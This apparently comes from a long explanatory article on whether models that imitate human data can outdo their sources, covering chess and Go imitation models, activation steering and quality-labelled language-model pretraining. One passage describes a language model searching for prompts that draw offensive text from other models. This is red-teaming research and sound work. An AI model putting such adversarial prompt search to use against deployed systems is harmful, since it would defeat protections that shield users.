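This is what one would expect if the model mainly avoids blunders. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every reply but one loses heavily. Lowering the temperature shifts the probability to that reply. A player can choose sensibly for most of a game and still lose it with one mistake in a position like this, so an average gain of 2 points per move can make a large difference to results.

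Fewer illegal moves probably explain little of the improvement. Karvonen's 50-million-parameter model chose legal moves 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 1, and ChessFormer had five tries to produce a legal move.

The effect may extend beyond chess. Zhang and colleagues tested several pretrained language models, ranging from 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on reading-comprehension questions and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. But this compares the models only with themselves at different temperatures, so it doesn't show that any of them answered better than the people who wrote their training text.

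### The best player and the best game

A rating summarises a player's results over many games, so ChessFormer 1000's higher rating means that it plays better on average than the best player in its training data. The experiment does not show whether it ever plays a better game than the best one it learned from.

A chess model that outplays the players it learned from may not surpass the best games in its training data. Suppose a weak player has a 90% chance of avoiding a blunder on each move. The chance of getting through 38 moves without one is 0.9^38, or about 2%, so a dataset with millions of games would contain tens of thousands without a blunder. A model that never blundered would beat every player on average, but its data would already include games of that kind. The long recipes discussed earlier were different because there were far too few examples to expect a perfect one among them.

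The model's moves needn't be unusual. Near a temperature of 0, it picks the move it predicts players like these are most likely to make, so only its consistency is exceptional. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise, and that they haven't shown any new abstract reasoning.

### Why the third model stopped at 1500

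Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from because their play was not diverse enough. They describe a 1000-rated player as roughly a 1500-rated player with noise added, but don't think the same relation holds between 1500 and 2000. Weak players make different mistakes, while better players may all overlook the same deep idea, and a vote can't recover a move that almost nobody considers.

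To measure diversity, they sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, roughly 3,000 positions per dataset. For each they calculated a normalised entropy:

diversity = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂(number of legal moves)

Here p is the share of players who chose each move. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. If players divide evenly between two of 32 legal moves, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 5, so the diversity is 0.2. Average diversity was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

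That fits the explanation but is fairly weak support for it. Positions that come up so often are mostly openings and some endgames, while the middle of the game, where many blunders happen, is almost absent. Entropy also rises as much when players split between two equally good openings as when they split between a good move and a losing one. And better players find the best move more often, so they will tend to agree more whatever their remaining errors look like.

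A simulation in the same paper has a similar weakness. Five experts sort points into ten classes, each using a noisy copy of the correct rule, and a model learns from 10,000 of their labels. The model beats the best expert when the noise is large and the temperature is low. But more noise makes the experts less accurate as well as more diverse. A test that varied diversity while holding skill fixed would be more informative. The three chess models can't be used to separate the effects of diversity and skill, because each model has a different level of skill.

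Another explanation may be that a network of this size that isn't given the board position can't get much beyond 1500, where all three models finished, however good its data are. Karvonen's results seem to support this. The games in that training set had an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen considered higher than the model's capability.

Newer matches are evidence against a fixed ceiling. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) introduced a 210-million-parameter model and played it against public chess models for 200 games each, with both sides always choosing their most probable legal move.

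| Opponent | Parameters | Training players | Lead of the new model, in Elo points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's model | 50 million | average rating 1,690 | 166 (122 to 216) |
| ChessFormer 1500 | 50 million | rated up to 1500 | 363 (309 to 434) |

The two opponents are about the same size, yet Karvonen's appears to be almost 200 points stronger. A network of 50 million parameters can play well above ChessFormer 1500's level when it learns from better players. The comparison is imperfect because the two models never played each other and their training differed in other ways, but it makes size alone an unlikely reason for the third model's failure.

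The network's limits do matter when the source players are very strong. Badanin fine-tuned a version of the new model separately on the games of each of 14 top players, including Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura. All the resulting models stayed within 40 points of the starting model's 1890 rating against Stockfish, and the Nakamura model, which came to resemble its player most, lost the most strength. Grandmasters also make occasional errors, but removing those errors helps little if the network can't reproduce the rest of their play.

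So the diversity explanation remains reasonable but unproven. Denoising improved the model trained on the weakest players by 450 points or more and the next weakest by about 200, but it did not clearly improve the third.

### When the errors agree

A majority vote helps when the voters make different errors, and other experiments test this more directly than the chess games do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote did worse because, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

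Those votes were between separate models. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how a single model learns from contradictory data. Small transformers learned from 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version of the data, every wrong solution contained a random error, while in the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

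In both versions, a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution half its probability. The models with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent rule. The second figure fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

The gap was wider when the models always took the most probable next character, as ChessFormer effectively does.

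| Parameters | Test problems solved after random errors | Solved after one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 52.8% | 35.5% |

At the three smaller sizes, the models trained on random errors didn't favour the correct solution in their probabilities. Krestnikov notes that the most probable output can still be the right answer, because many different errors share the remaining probability. The same arithmetic applies to the vote between the two chess players.

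When errors follow one consistent rule, they aren't split among different wrong answers, so models tend to prefer whichever solution is more common. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20, in 90%. The pattern also held in models with up to about 3 billion parameters, where preference shifted somewhat toward the correct solution when errors were random but not when they followed a consistent rule. Preference did shift toward the correct solution for one false rule that was built differently, and Krestnikov cannot explain why.

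### Simulated experts with different knowledge

Chess players all do the same thing with varying skill, but Abreu and colleagues wanted to know what a model can gain from sources who know different things. To control exactly who knew what, they built an artificial world by taking the structure of a real database of facts and replacing the names with invented ones. This world had about 25,000 people, places and other items connected by 54,500 facts. Because the names were fictional, the language model couldn't have seen any of the facts before.

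Each simulated expert had its own copy of this world, with some facts correct and others replaced by plausible mistakes, such as the wrong country. The experts wrote short paragraphs in a fixed form ("The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss"). A language model trained on these paragraphs was then tested on whether it could complete such sentences correctly.

In the denoising experiment, every expert knew each fact with the same probability and made errors independently of the others. The model learned from 10 million paragraphs. A model trained on 100 experts who were each right 20% of the time answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of the experts.

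The number of experts matters because a correct answer needs enough votes to stand out. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones. With five experts, the right answer gets two or more votes only 26% of the time. In another 41% of cases it gets one vote and, if the four errors all differ, ties with four wrong answers. A vote among five would then be right only about a third of the time.

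#### Choosing the right expert

The proof that plain imitation can't beat the best source assumes that every source is equally likely to write about every subject. In practice, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu and colleagues show that when this assumption doesn't hold, a model can beat its sources without low-temperature sampling.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so both average 60% on an even mix of questions. If they each write half the text in each field, a model that imitates them also averages 60%. If each supplies 80% of the text in their own field, the model is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, because it reproduces the better source more often in each field.

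For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a plain imitator can transcend only if

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is a source's expected reward on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that comes from the source, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever writes more on a subject should tend to be the one who knows it better. The lawyer and the cryptographer satisfy this, with a value of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The condition isn't sufficient, though. A source who is better at everything will always beat a mixture of itself with a worse one.

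In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different areas of strength. Individual experts knew only 1% or 10% of all facts. A setting α controlled how far they stuck to what they knew, with an expert of accuracy s in an area writing down each fact there with probability

αs + (1 − α)

Suppose 100 experts write about one area. One, the specialist, knows it perfectly, and the other 99 are right 1% of the time. At α = 1, the specialist always writes down a given fact, and the other 99 together contribute about one statement on it. At α = 0.8, those 99 contribute about 21 statements, nearly all wrong. As expected, accuracy rose with α and came close to 100% with enough experts.

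Abreu and colleagues present this as the way to overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. But the procedure they describe appears to draw each expert's errors separately, so part of the result here too may come from voting, which cancels out scattered errors.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tries to account for unequal skill more explicitly. It treats each demonstrator's behaviour as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal play in unknown proportions, and tries to recover the optimal part. This assumes that demonstrators differ only in how often they play optimally, which is a stronger version of the idea that a 1000-rated player is a 1500-rated player with added noise.

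#### Joining facts that no expert holds together

The last experiment tested the model on questions that none of the experts could answer. One expert might know who wrote a certain film, and another might know which award that writer received. Neither knows which award the film's writer received, and the answer does not appear in the training text. The model must combine facts from different sources to answer.

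For this, Abreu and colleagues used a larger language model with a billion parameters. Its training text contained the single facts, almost all of which it learned, and up to 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps. The two-step facts taught it what a two-step question looks like. The researchers then tested it on about 65,000 two-step facts for which no single expert knew both steps.

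| Method | Correct on facts that no expert knew |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training with all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in several ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate step first | over 60% |

Every expert would score zero on these questions, so no source could have supplied the correct answers. Comparing the results with guessing shows that joining facts accounted for at most 14 points in the standard version. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but varying their wording didn't help.

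Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner that prefers simple solutions will start to combine facts once memorising the two-step examples takes more storage than keeping a table of single facts and looking things up twice. Memorising would need 80,000 entries and the table about 54,500, so in theory the model should have combined facts unless the double lookup itself took as much storage as about 25,000 entries or more. The model still missed two thirds of the questions, which suggests that real training follows this preference only loosely.

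Writing out the intermediate step made the largest difference. The model first names the film's writer and then the award, so each step requires only a fact that some expert knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces combining facts to finding the right source twice. It also means a model can have learned both facts and still fail to combine them until it writes out the first.

All the correct answers follow from facts the experts had between them. The framework leaves out "skill discovery", which would mean finding something that can't be put together from those facts.

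## Chess and Go models told which rating to imitate

ChessFormer had no setting for skill, but other models of human play do. Some learn only from players in a narrow band of ratings, while newer ones take a rating as an input, so a user can ask for play like that of a 1200-rated or 2500-rated player. These are quality-conditioned models, with the rating used as the quality score.

Models that imitate weak players often outplay them, but models built with the same methods tend to play worse than the strong players they imitate. In the tests so far, asking for a top rating hasn't produced better play than that of the strongest people in the data.

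### Nine networks and three bots

CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind the chess engine Maia, trained nine networks on Lichess games only to predict the move a person would make. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that searching through possible continuations tends to make the predictions worse, so the networks don't look ahead before choosing a move.

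Three of the nine play on Lichess as bots, so they have ratings on the same site as the people they learned from.

| Bot | Players it learned from | Blitz rating | Difference from the middle of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1459 | +309 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1498 | −52 |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1644 to 1686 | −306 to −264 |

The weakest bot is rated 260 points above the best players in its band, and the strongest is rated more than 200 points below the worst players in its band. These two bots are only about 200 points apart, although the lowest and highest bands are 800 points apart.

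The ratings come from undated profile pages and vary a little. Lichess listed maia1 at 1459, while *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recorded 1487. Lichess listed maia9 at 1644 on one page and 1686 on a later one. Its rating in rapid games, which are slower than blitz, was 1751, still below its band. The middle bot, maia5, is harder to place because Lichess listed it at 1498 in blitz but 1686 in bullet, the fastest kind of chess, where people have little of the thinking time that the network doesn't need.

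Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the rating band it learned from. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, which is the same voting effect as in ChessFormer. This account fits maia1 well, but maia9's ratings contradict it.

A test on puzzles also found little difference between the networks. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess user jk_182 gave 20,552 tactical puzzles to the networks trained on the 1100, 1500 and 1900 rating bands, and counted a puzzle as solved if the first move was right. The networks' performance ratings were 1411, 1434 and 1435. In most positions, all the networks chose the same move.

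Mistakes that players share limit how strong even the weakest bot can get. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. This is evidence against a possibility CSSLab had considered, that weak players mix good moves with random blunders nobody could predict.

Shared mistakes may also explain why maia9 gains less from the vote than maia1 does, but they explain less convincingly why maia9 ends up so far below its sources. The network may fail to reproduce much of what a 1900-rated player does, and a newer model can be used to check this.

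### The cost of imitating a strong player

Allie, a transformer with 355 million parameters, learned from 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, balanced the games so that each 100-point band appeared about equally often, and placed both players' ratings at the start of every game. They represented a rating k by mixing two learned vectors:

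input for k = γ × weak vector + (1 − γ) × strong vector, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 500 gives the weak vector alone, 3000 gives the strong vector alone, and 2500 gives a mixture of 20% weak and 80% strong. Because nearby ratings have similar inputs, the model can learn about play at 2510 from games played at 2490. The formula can also be applied to 3500, which gives −20% of the weak vector and 120% of the strong one, a mixture far outside the normal human range.

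The researchers put Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess and collected 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They calculated a performance rating, the rating at which a player would be expected to get the same results.

| Version of Allie | Rating requested | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at a temperature of 1 | Same as opponent | 1134 | 2136 |
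| Always plays the most probable move | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Searches equally at every move | Same as opponent | 1180 | 2318 |
| Searches more at difficult moves | Same as opponent | 1196 | 2528 |

The first row tests plain imitation. A perfect imitator of 2500-rated players would copy their mistakes too and perform at about 2500. Allie came within 34 points of the requested level when imitating 1100-rated players but fell about 360 points short when imitating 2500-rated players, so the shortfall comes from imperfect imitation.

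Always playing the most probable move recovered 124 of those points but left Allie 240 points below the requested rating. The same version's estimated rating of 1799 against weak players is less informative than its figure against strong players. The 1799 corresponds to a score of about 98%, and when a player wins nearly every game, a few accidents can lower the estimate by hundreds of points.

Search closed the gap. The last version of Allie tries out about 50 continuations on average before each move, and more in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer. It judges them with its own estimate of who is winning, which it learned from the results of human games. This brought it level with the 2500-rated players, though the strongest human players are rated around 3000. No version of Allie was set to a rating above its opponents' range, which ended at 2600.

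The Maia networks' results cast doubt on these figures. Each opponent faced the Maia trained on the closest rating band, so 2500-rated players faced the one trained on players rated in the 1900s. It performed at 2138, above its band and about 450 points above its usual blitz rating of 1686. At that rating, it should score only 1 or 2% against players above 2400, but it scored 12.5%. Strong players may take less care against a bot, and rating formulas can be unreliable when the gap is this large.

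The bot's ordinary rating is based on far more games, so it is probably the better guide, but the match result makes it less certain how far maia9 falls below its sources. If games against strong players do overstate the bots' strength, Allie's real shortfall at 2500 is larger than the table shows.

### Ratings of 2000 and over, and of 5000

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' skill levels as input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-2's 11 skill settings, which range from below 1100 to 2000 and over. The top setting covers everyone from a good club player to a world champion, so a user can't ask specifically for a champion's play, let alone for better play.

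Jiao and colleagues studied what changes inside Maia-2 when its rating setting changes. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They then used simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to the queen, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time on average, with almost no difference between settings. When the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

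So at low settings Maia-2 seems to compute much of the information it needs for a better move without using it. Requesting a higher rating can make the model use that information. This experiment could not show whether any goes unused at the highest setting, because the retrained layer learned from moves that Maia-2 already chose at that setting, and the researchers left out positions where it fails there.

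*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 in May 2026, and this model accepts requests for higher ratings. Like Allie, it mixes a weak and a strong vector, but its weak vector stands for a rating of 0 and its strong one for 5000. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a change of rating as movement along a single straight line.

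A rating of 3000 corresponds to 60% of the strong vector, and a rating of 4000 to 80%. Monroe and colleagues call the strong end of the scale "engine-level", but the model was trained on human blitz games, which include no play at that level. No training example therefore constrains how the network responds there, as with a Decision Transformer given a target far above its data.

Researchers usually test these models by how often they predict the move a person made. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 does so 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. This test can't measure how well the model plays when set to a rating of 4000, because there are no human moves at that rating to compare with. To find out, someone would have to run games with the model at that setting. The project's website, Maia Chess, offers ratings from 600 to 2600.

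### Ranks and dates in Go

KataGo is a Go program that became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. In July 2024 its developers released a network that imitates people. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it was trained on a large number of human games across all ranks and periods. Go ranks run from about 20 or 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan for the best players. A user can set the rank it imitates, or choose professional play from a particular year as far back as 1800.

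KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, show how the network's predictions for one position change with the player's rank. At 20 kyu, it predicts that the player will simply follow the opponent's last move. At 9 dan, it predicts a move at a specific weak point, which KataGo's analysis rates as one of the best moves available.

The notes also warn that, without search, the network picks moves as a top player would by first instinct, without working out the consequences, so it predicts high-dan players less accurately. Allie had the same weakness at 2500. The notes give no playing strength for any rank, so they don't establish how the 9-dan setting compares with 9-dan players. As a rough indication, older bots that learned from online or professional games reached 4 or 5 dan without search, according to *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum thread about the release.

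Setting the date differs from setting the rating. The thread describes a sharp change in the network's predictions between 2017 and 2018, when professionals began invading the corner early in the game after the program AlphaZero appeared. With the date set to 2018, the network plays the new opening because its training data contain it. If the data had ended in 2015, the network would have had to produce the change without examples, and it is hard to see what in the earlier games would have indicated which habit to drop.

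### Pushing a model towards skill from the inside

Karvonen's chess model receives no ratings, but it estimates the players' skill from their moves. Karvonen found a way to alter that estimate directly:

1. Run the model on 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and record its internal activity between turns 25 and 35.
2. Subtract the average for the weak games from the average for the strong games. The result is a skill vector, v.
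3. While the model plays, replace its internal state x with x + αv, where α sets the size of the push.

Subtracting the vector should make the model play worse. Karvonen tested both adding and subtracting it on two sizes of model. In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated around 1300. In half the conditions, the games began after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

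| Parameters | Start of the game | No push | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The larger model's gain is about 23 Elo points from a normal start and about 230 after random moves. The likely reason is that random moves look like very weak play, so the model continues the game as a very weak player would. A classifier that read the model's estimate of skill put 99.4% of the games with random openings in the low-skill group. Adding the vector corrects this estimate and restores part of the ability the model already had.

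In normal games, the intervention had little ability to restore, probably because the model was already playing about as well as it could. By the Elo formula, scoring 72.3% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of roughly 1470. Stockfish's scale may not match Lichess's, but there is no evidence here that the intervention made the model stronger than the better players in its training data.

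Larger pushes didn't help either. The larger model did best with α = 0.1 at each of five layers, a total of about half the difference between weak and strong games. Pushes that are much too large make the model produce illegal moves and random characters. These large pushes are the closest any of these experiments comes to requesting more skill than the data contain, and they broke the model's output without first improving its play.

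A user can also ask a general language model to imitate a given rating by putting that rating, such as 3000 or 3500, in the header of a game written in PGN, the standard chess notation. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 games in this notation and found that it predicted 53.7% of human moves, ahead of Maia's 51.6% and behind Allie's 55.7%. These figures measure how well it imitates people in general, but not how strong it is or how a high rating in the header affects its play. If Karvonen's result carries over, a high rating should help most when something else in the prompt, such as a strange opening, has led the model to predict weak play.

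### Learning from one strong engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, trained networks to reproduce the evaluations of positions and moves that the chess engine Stockfish 16 computes by searching. To play, a network evaluates every legal move without searching and picks the one it rates highest.

Monroe and colleagues entered three of these networks in a tournament of programs that play without search. They fixed the largest network's rating at 2299, the figure its developers had reported, and rated the others relative to it.

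| Parameters | Rating |
|---|---|
| 9 million | 2044 |
| 136 million | 2257 |
| 270 million | 2299 |

These ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't comparable with Allie's. Monroe and colleagues describe such networks as reaching grandmaster strength, but the networks' teacher, Stockfish, is far stronger than any grandmaster.

The maia1 bot could drop mistakes that its many sources didn't share, but a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations has only one source. If Stockfish consistently misjudges a type of position, the training data has no other evaluations to offset the error. The network might still average out some errors that vary between similar positions, but any such gain was small compared with what it failed to learn. A network 30 times larger was 255 points stronger, which suggests that much of the gap to Stockfish comes from the network's own mistakes.

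A strong teacher still matters a great deal. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network behind the teacher's search made almost no difference to the student, and they concluded that the strength of the teacher's play mattered far more. They trained a network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. The network reached a rating of 2374 when it played its preferred move and 2466 when it compared the positions after every legal move. When they combined it with Leela's search, the engine was rated over 100 points higher than a version with an older network, and it beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

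## Language models trained on text labelled by quality

A language model can take a grade for its text as input, just as the chess models in the previous section take a player's rating. Developers put a label such as "good" or "bad" before each training passage, train the model as usual to predict the next token, and then prompt it with the label "good". Researchers call this conditional pretraining when they do it during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text.

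Quality labels can make a model's output much better than the average of its training data. The main studies didn't test whether the output was better than the best text in the data, and in the study with the clearest figures, it didn't match the text labelled good.

### Sentences marked good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to avoid three faults. For each fault, a program scored the training data, sentence by sentence for ordinary text and line by line for code.

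| Fault | What the program measured | Score that counted as good |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive text | Estimated probability that the text is toxic | 0.00056 or less |
| Personal information | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, per character | 0 |
| Untidy Python code | Violations of the official style guide, per character | 0 |

The software put a "good" marker before pieces of text that met the threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, except for about 1% that it left unmarked. Marking single sentences or lines worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

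Each finished model then wrote 4,096 short texts. Their average toxicity was 0.0141 for a model trained without markers and 0.0011, about 13 times lower, for the model trained with markers and prompted with "good". A model without markers imitates everything it has read, so its score is a rough estimate of the data's average toxicity, and the model trained with markers scored well below it.

The output was still worse than the good part of the data. No good sentence had a toxicity above 0.00056, and the average output had about twice that. This comparison is rough, because the classifier scored the model's texts whole instead of sentence by sentence. The comparison is clearer for personal information. The detector found none in the good sentences, but about one item every 770 characters in the output. One reason may be that the model received a single "good" marker at the start of each text,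 whereas in training nearly every sentence had its own marker.

Korbak and colleagues did not compare their models' output with the best training text. For personal information and code style, the output could not have beaten that text, because zero is a perfect score and many training sentences and lines of code already had it. The scores also measure only the absence of a fault, so a dull paragraph can score well if it is harmless.

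A label helps because a model without one has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this guess as a sum over the possible kinds of text f:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, f) · P(f | text so far)

Suppose a story opens clumsily, and the model gives an 80% probability that it is bad writing. If good writing continues with a good sentence 90% of the time and bad writing does so 20% of the time, the model's next sentence has a 34% chance of being good (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). Labelling the story "good" removes the model's uncertainty about its quality and raises this chance to 90%.

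In practice the prompt still has some influence. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that lead to offensive text. The most effective prompts produced text with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the model trained without markers and 0.16 from the model trained with them.

### What a label can request

When given the label "good", a perfectly trained model reproduces the texts with that label in their original proportions, as an ideal Decision Transformer does with successful episodes. Its output is therefore, on average, as good as the average text in that group, which depends on the quality threshold for the label.

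| Documents labelled good | Average quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.8 |
| Best 10% | 1.8 |
| Best 1% | 2.7 |
| The single best document | about 4.9 |

A stricter threshold raises the average quality of the top group but leaves fewer examples in it, and even the best 1% of documents are typically far worse than the single best one. The model would occasionally match that document, because it belongs to the top group, but the user has no label for anything better.

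A numeric label separates the top group into finer grades than a threshold does. At the village fair, the label "9" applies only to Cleo's pie, whereas "6 or more" also covers Ben's three ordinary pies. A user can also type a number that no example received. Training then doesn't determine what the model should do, just as it doesn't for a Decision Transformer given a return above those in its data.

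Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, labelled web pages with scores from a program that estimates how educational a page is. The program scores pages from 0 to 5, but the collection they used keeps only pages that round to 3 or more, so the labels were 3, 4 and 5. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of these pages, averaged 46.6% on nine tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The same kind of model trained without labels averaged 46.7%. Prompting the labelled model with "Quality Score: 5" raised its average to 47.0%.

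The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o give marks out of ten to short continuations of 50 prompts. They generated some of these with the guidance formula from the design problems, which exaggerates the effect of a label, using a strength of w = 0.5.

| Topic | Training | No request | Request for a 5 | Request with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | With quality labels | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 |
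| Health | Without labels | 8.37 | 8.22 | 8.09 |
| History | With quality labels | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 |
| History | Without labels | 5.52 | 5.68 | 7.04 |

The plain request made no difference for health and added 0.3 for history, where the marks varied by about 0.2 between repeated runs. Guidance helped more, but for history it helped the other model most, which had never seen a quality label in training and so could only have treated "Quality Score: 5" as ordinary words. There is therefore only weak evidence that the labels taught the model to write better on request. GPT-4o didn't mark the web pages that scored 5, so the study doesn't show how the continuations compare with them.

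Strong guidance can also ruin a text. A model given a label for fashion blogs and a guidance strength of w = 3 wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested whether the three grades were too coarse. They kept each score to one decimal place and wrote it as a number from 25 to 50. This time the labels helped. The model averaged 47.3% and needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained without labels on 100 billion.

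That gain came from better learning, since the model received an empty label during the tests. *Beyond URLs* does not report what happens when a user asks for a 50 or a 55. The number is also only a program's estimate, so a page rated 55 might not be more educational than one rated 50.

In a variant of the experiment, the two-digit score came after the page, and the model predicted it very accurately. A language model can evidently learn to recognise this kind of quality, but that doesn't mean it can write a page that would score higher than any it has read.

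### Addresses, grammars and internal features

A label can identify a text's source instead of grading its quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website before each page, then left it out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training gave 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

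A user can then put a site's address before a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. With Wikipedia's address, the model's writing was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's. Adding a suitable site's address works like filtering, because it makes the model imitate that kind of source more often.

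The researchers also made up addresses to suit each test, such as one for a site called Fact Quiz Master, and the average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. No page in the data came from these invented sites, so the model must have worked out what to do from the words in their names. The researchers compared these results only with those of the same model without an address, so they don't show that the answers were better than those on real trivia sites.

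In another version, a random string of characters replaced each site's name, and the model did just as well on the tests. Grouping pages by source is therefore enough to improve training. But a newly invented random string would not be a useful label, because it has no connection to anything in the data.

Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages whose grammars they controlled completely. Each grammar had five levels, and each level used one of two sets of rules, giving 32 grammars. Half the training sentences came with labels for some or all of the levels. The models then completed sentences without any labels, and the researchers counted how many were grammatical.

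| Levels labelled in training | Opening of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models that could rely on labels in training were bad at recognising a grammar from a short opening. With a longer opening, they caught up with the model trained without labels, and some did better. Their average predictions improved only when they also received labels during the test.

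These labels identified rules, not quality, but the results for quality grades of 3, 4 and 5 show a similar pattern. The model trained with those grades averaged 45.8% on questions without worked examples, compared with 46.7% for the model trained on unlabelled text. The two models scored almost the same when five worked examples came before the questions. Users can avoid some of this problem by supplying the label.

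Castillo and colleagues increased the number of labels from two to 844. They used a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or style. They discarded the unclear features, grouped the rest into 844 units, and labelled each short segment of training text with units that were active in it and others that were not. A separate part of the new model processes these labels so that the text can't overwrite them.

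A user can request combinations of the 844 units that no training passage contains. The tests covered 100 concepts, and a language model judged how strongly each concept appeared in the output, how fluent the text was and whether it followed instructions. The tests didn't examine whether the output was better than the training text. The new model, which has 3 billion parameters, expressed the concepts about as strongly as a model of similar size that received the request in its prompt, but the new model's overall writing quality was lower. The prompted model had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

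### Grades in fine-tuning

Developers also use quality labels in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on more specialised data. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote programs for coding contests in 2022, was fine-tuned on people's submissions, each tagged as correct or incorrect and with the problem's difficulty and type. DeepMind always set the tag to "correct" when generating programs. The tag had no higher grade, and the data already contained many correct programs. AlphaCode placed around the middle of the human competitors, so it beat many of the people it learned from but not the best ones.

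OpenChat, a chatbot from 2023, learned from conversations labelled according to which model had written the answers, GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. It then used the GPT-4 label when answering users. Because that label refers to the best source in the training data, a perfect imitator would only match GPT-4. GPT-4 still outperformed OpenChat in tests by OpenChat's developers.

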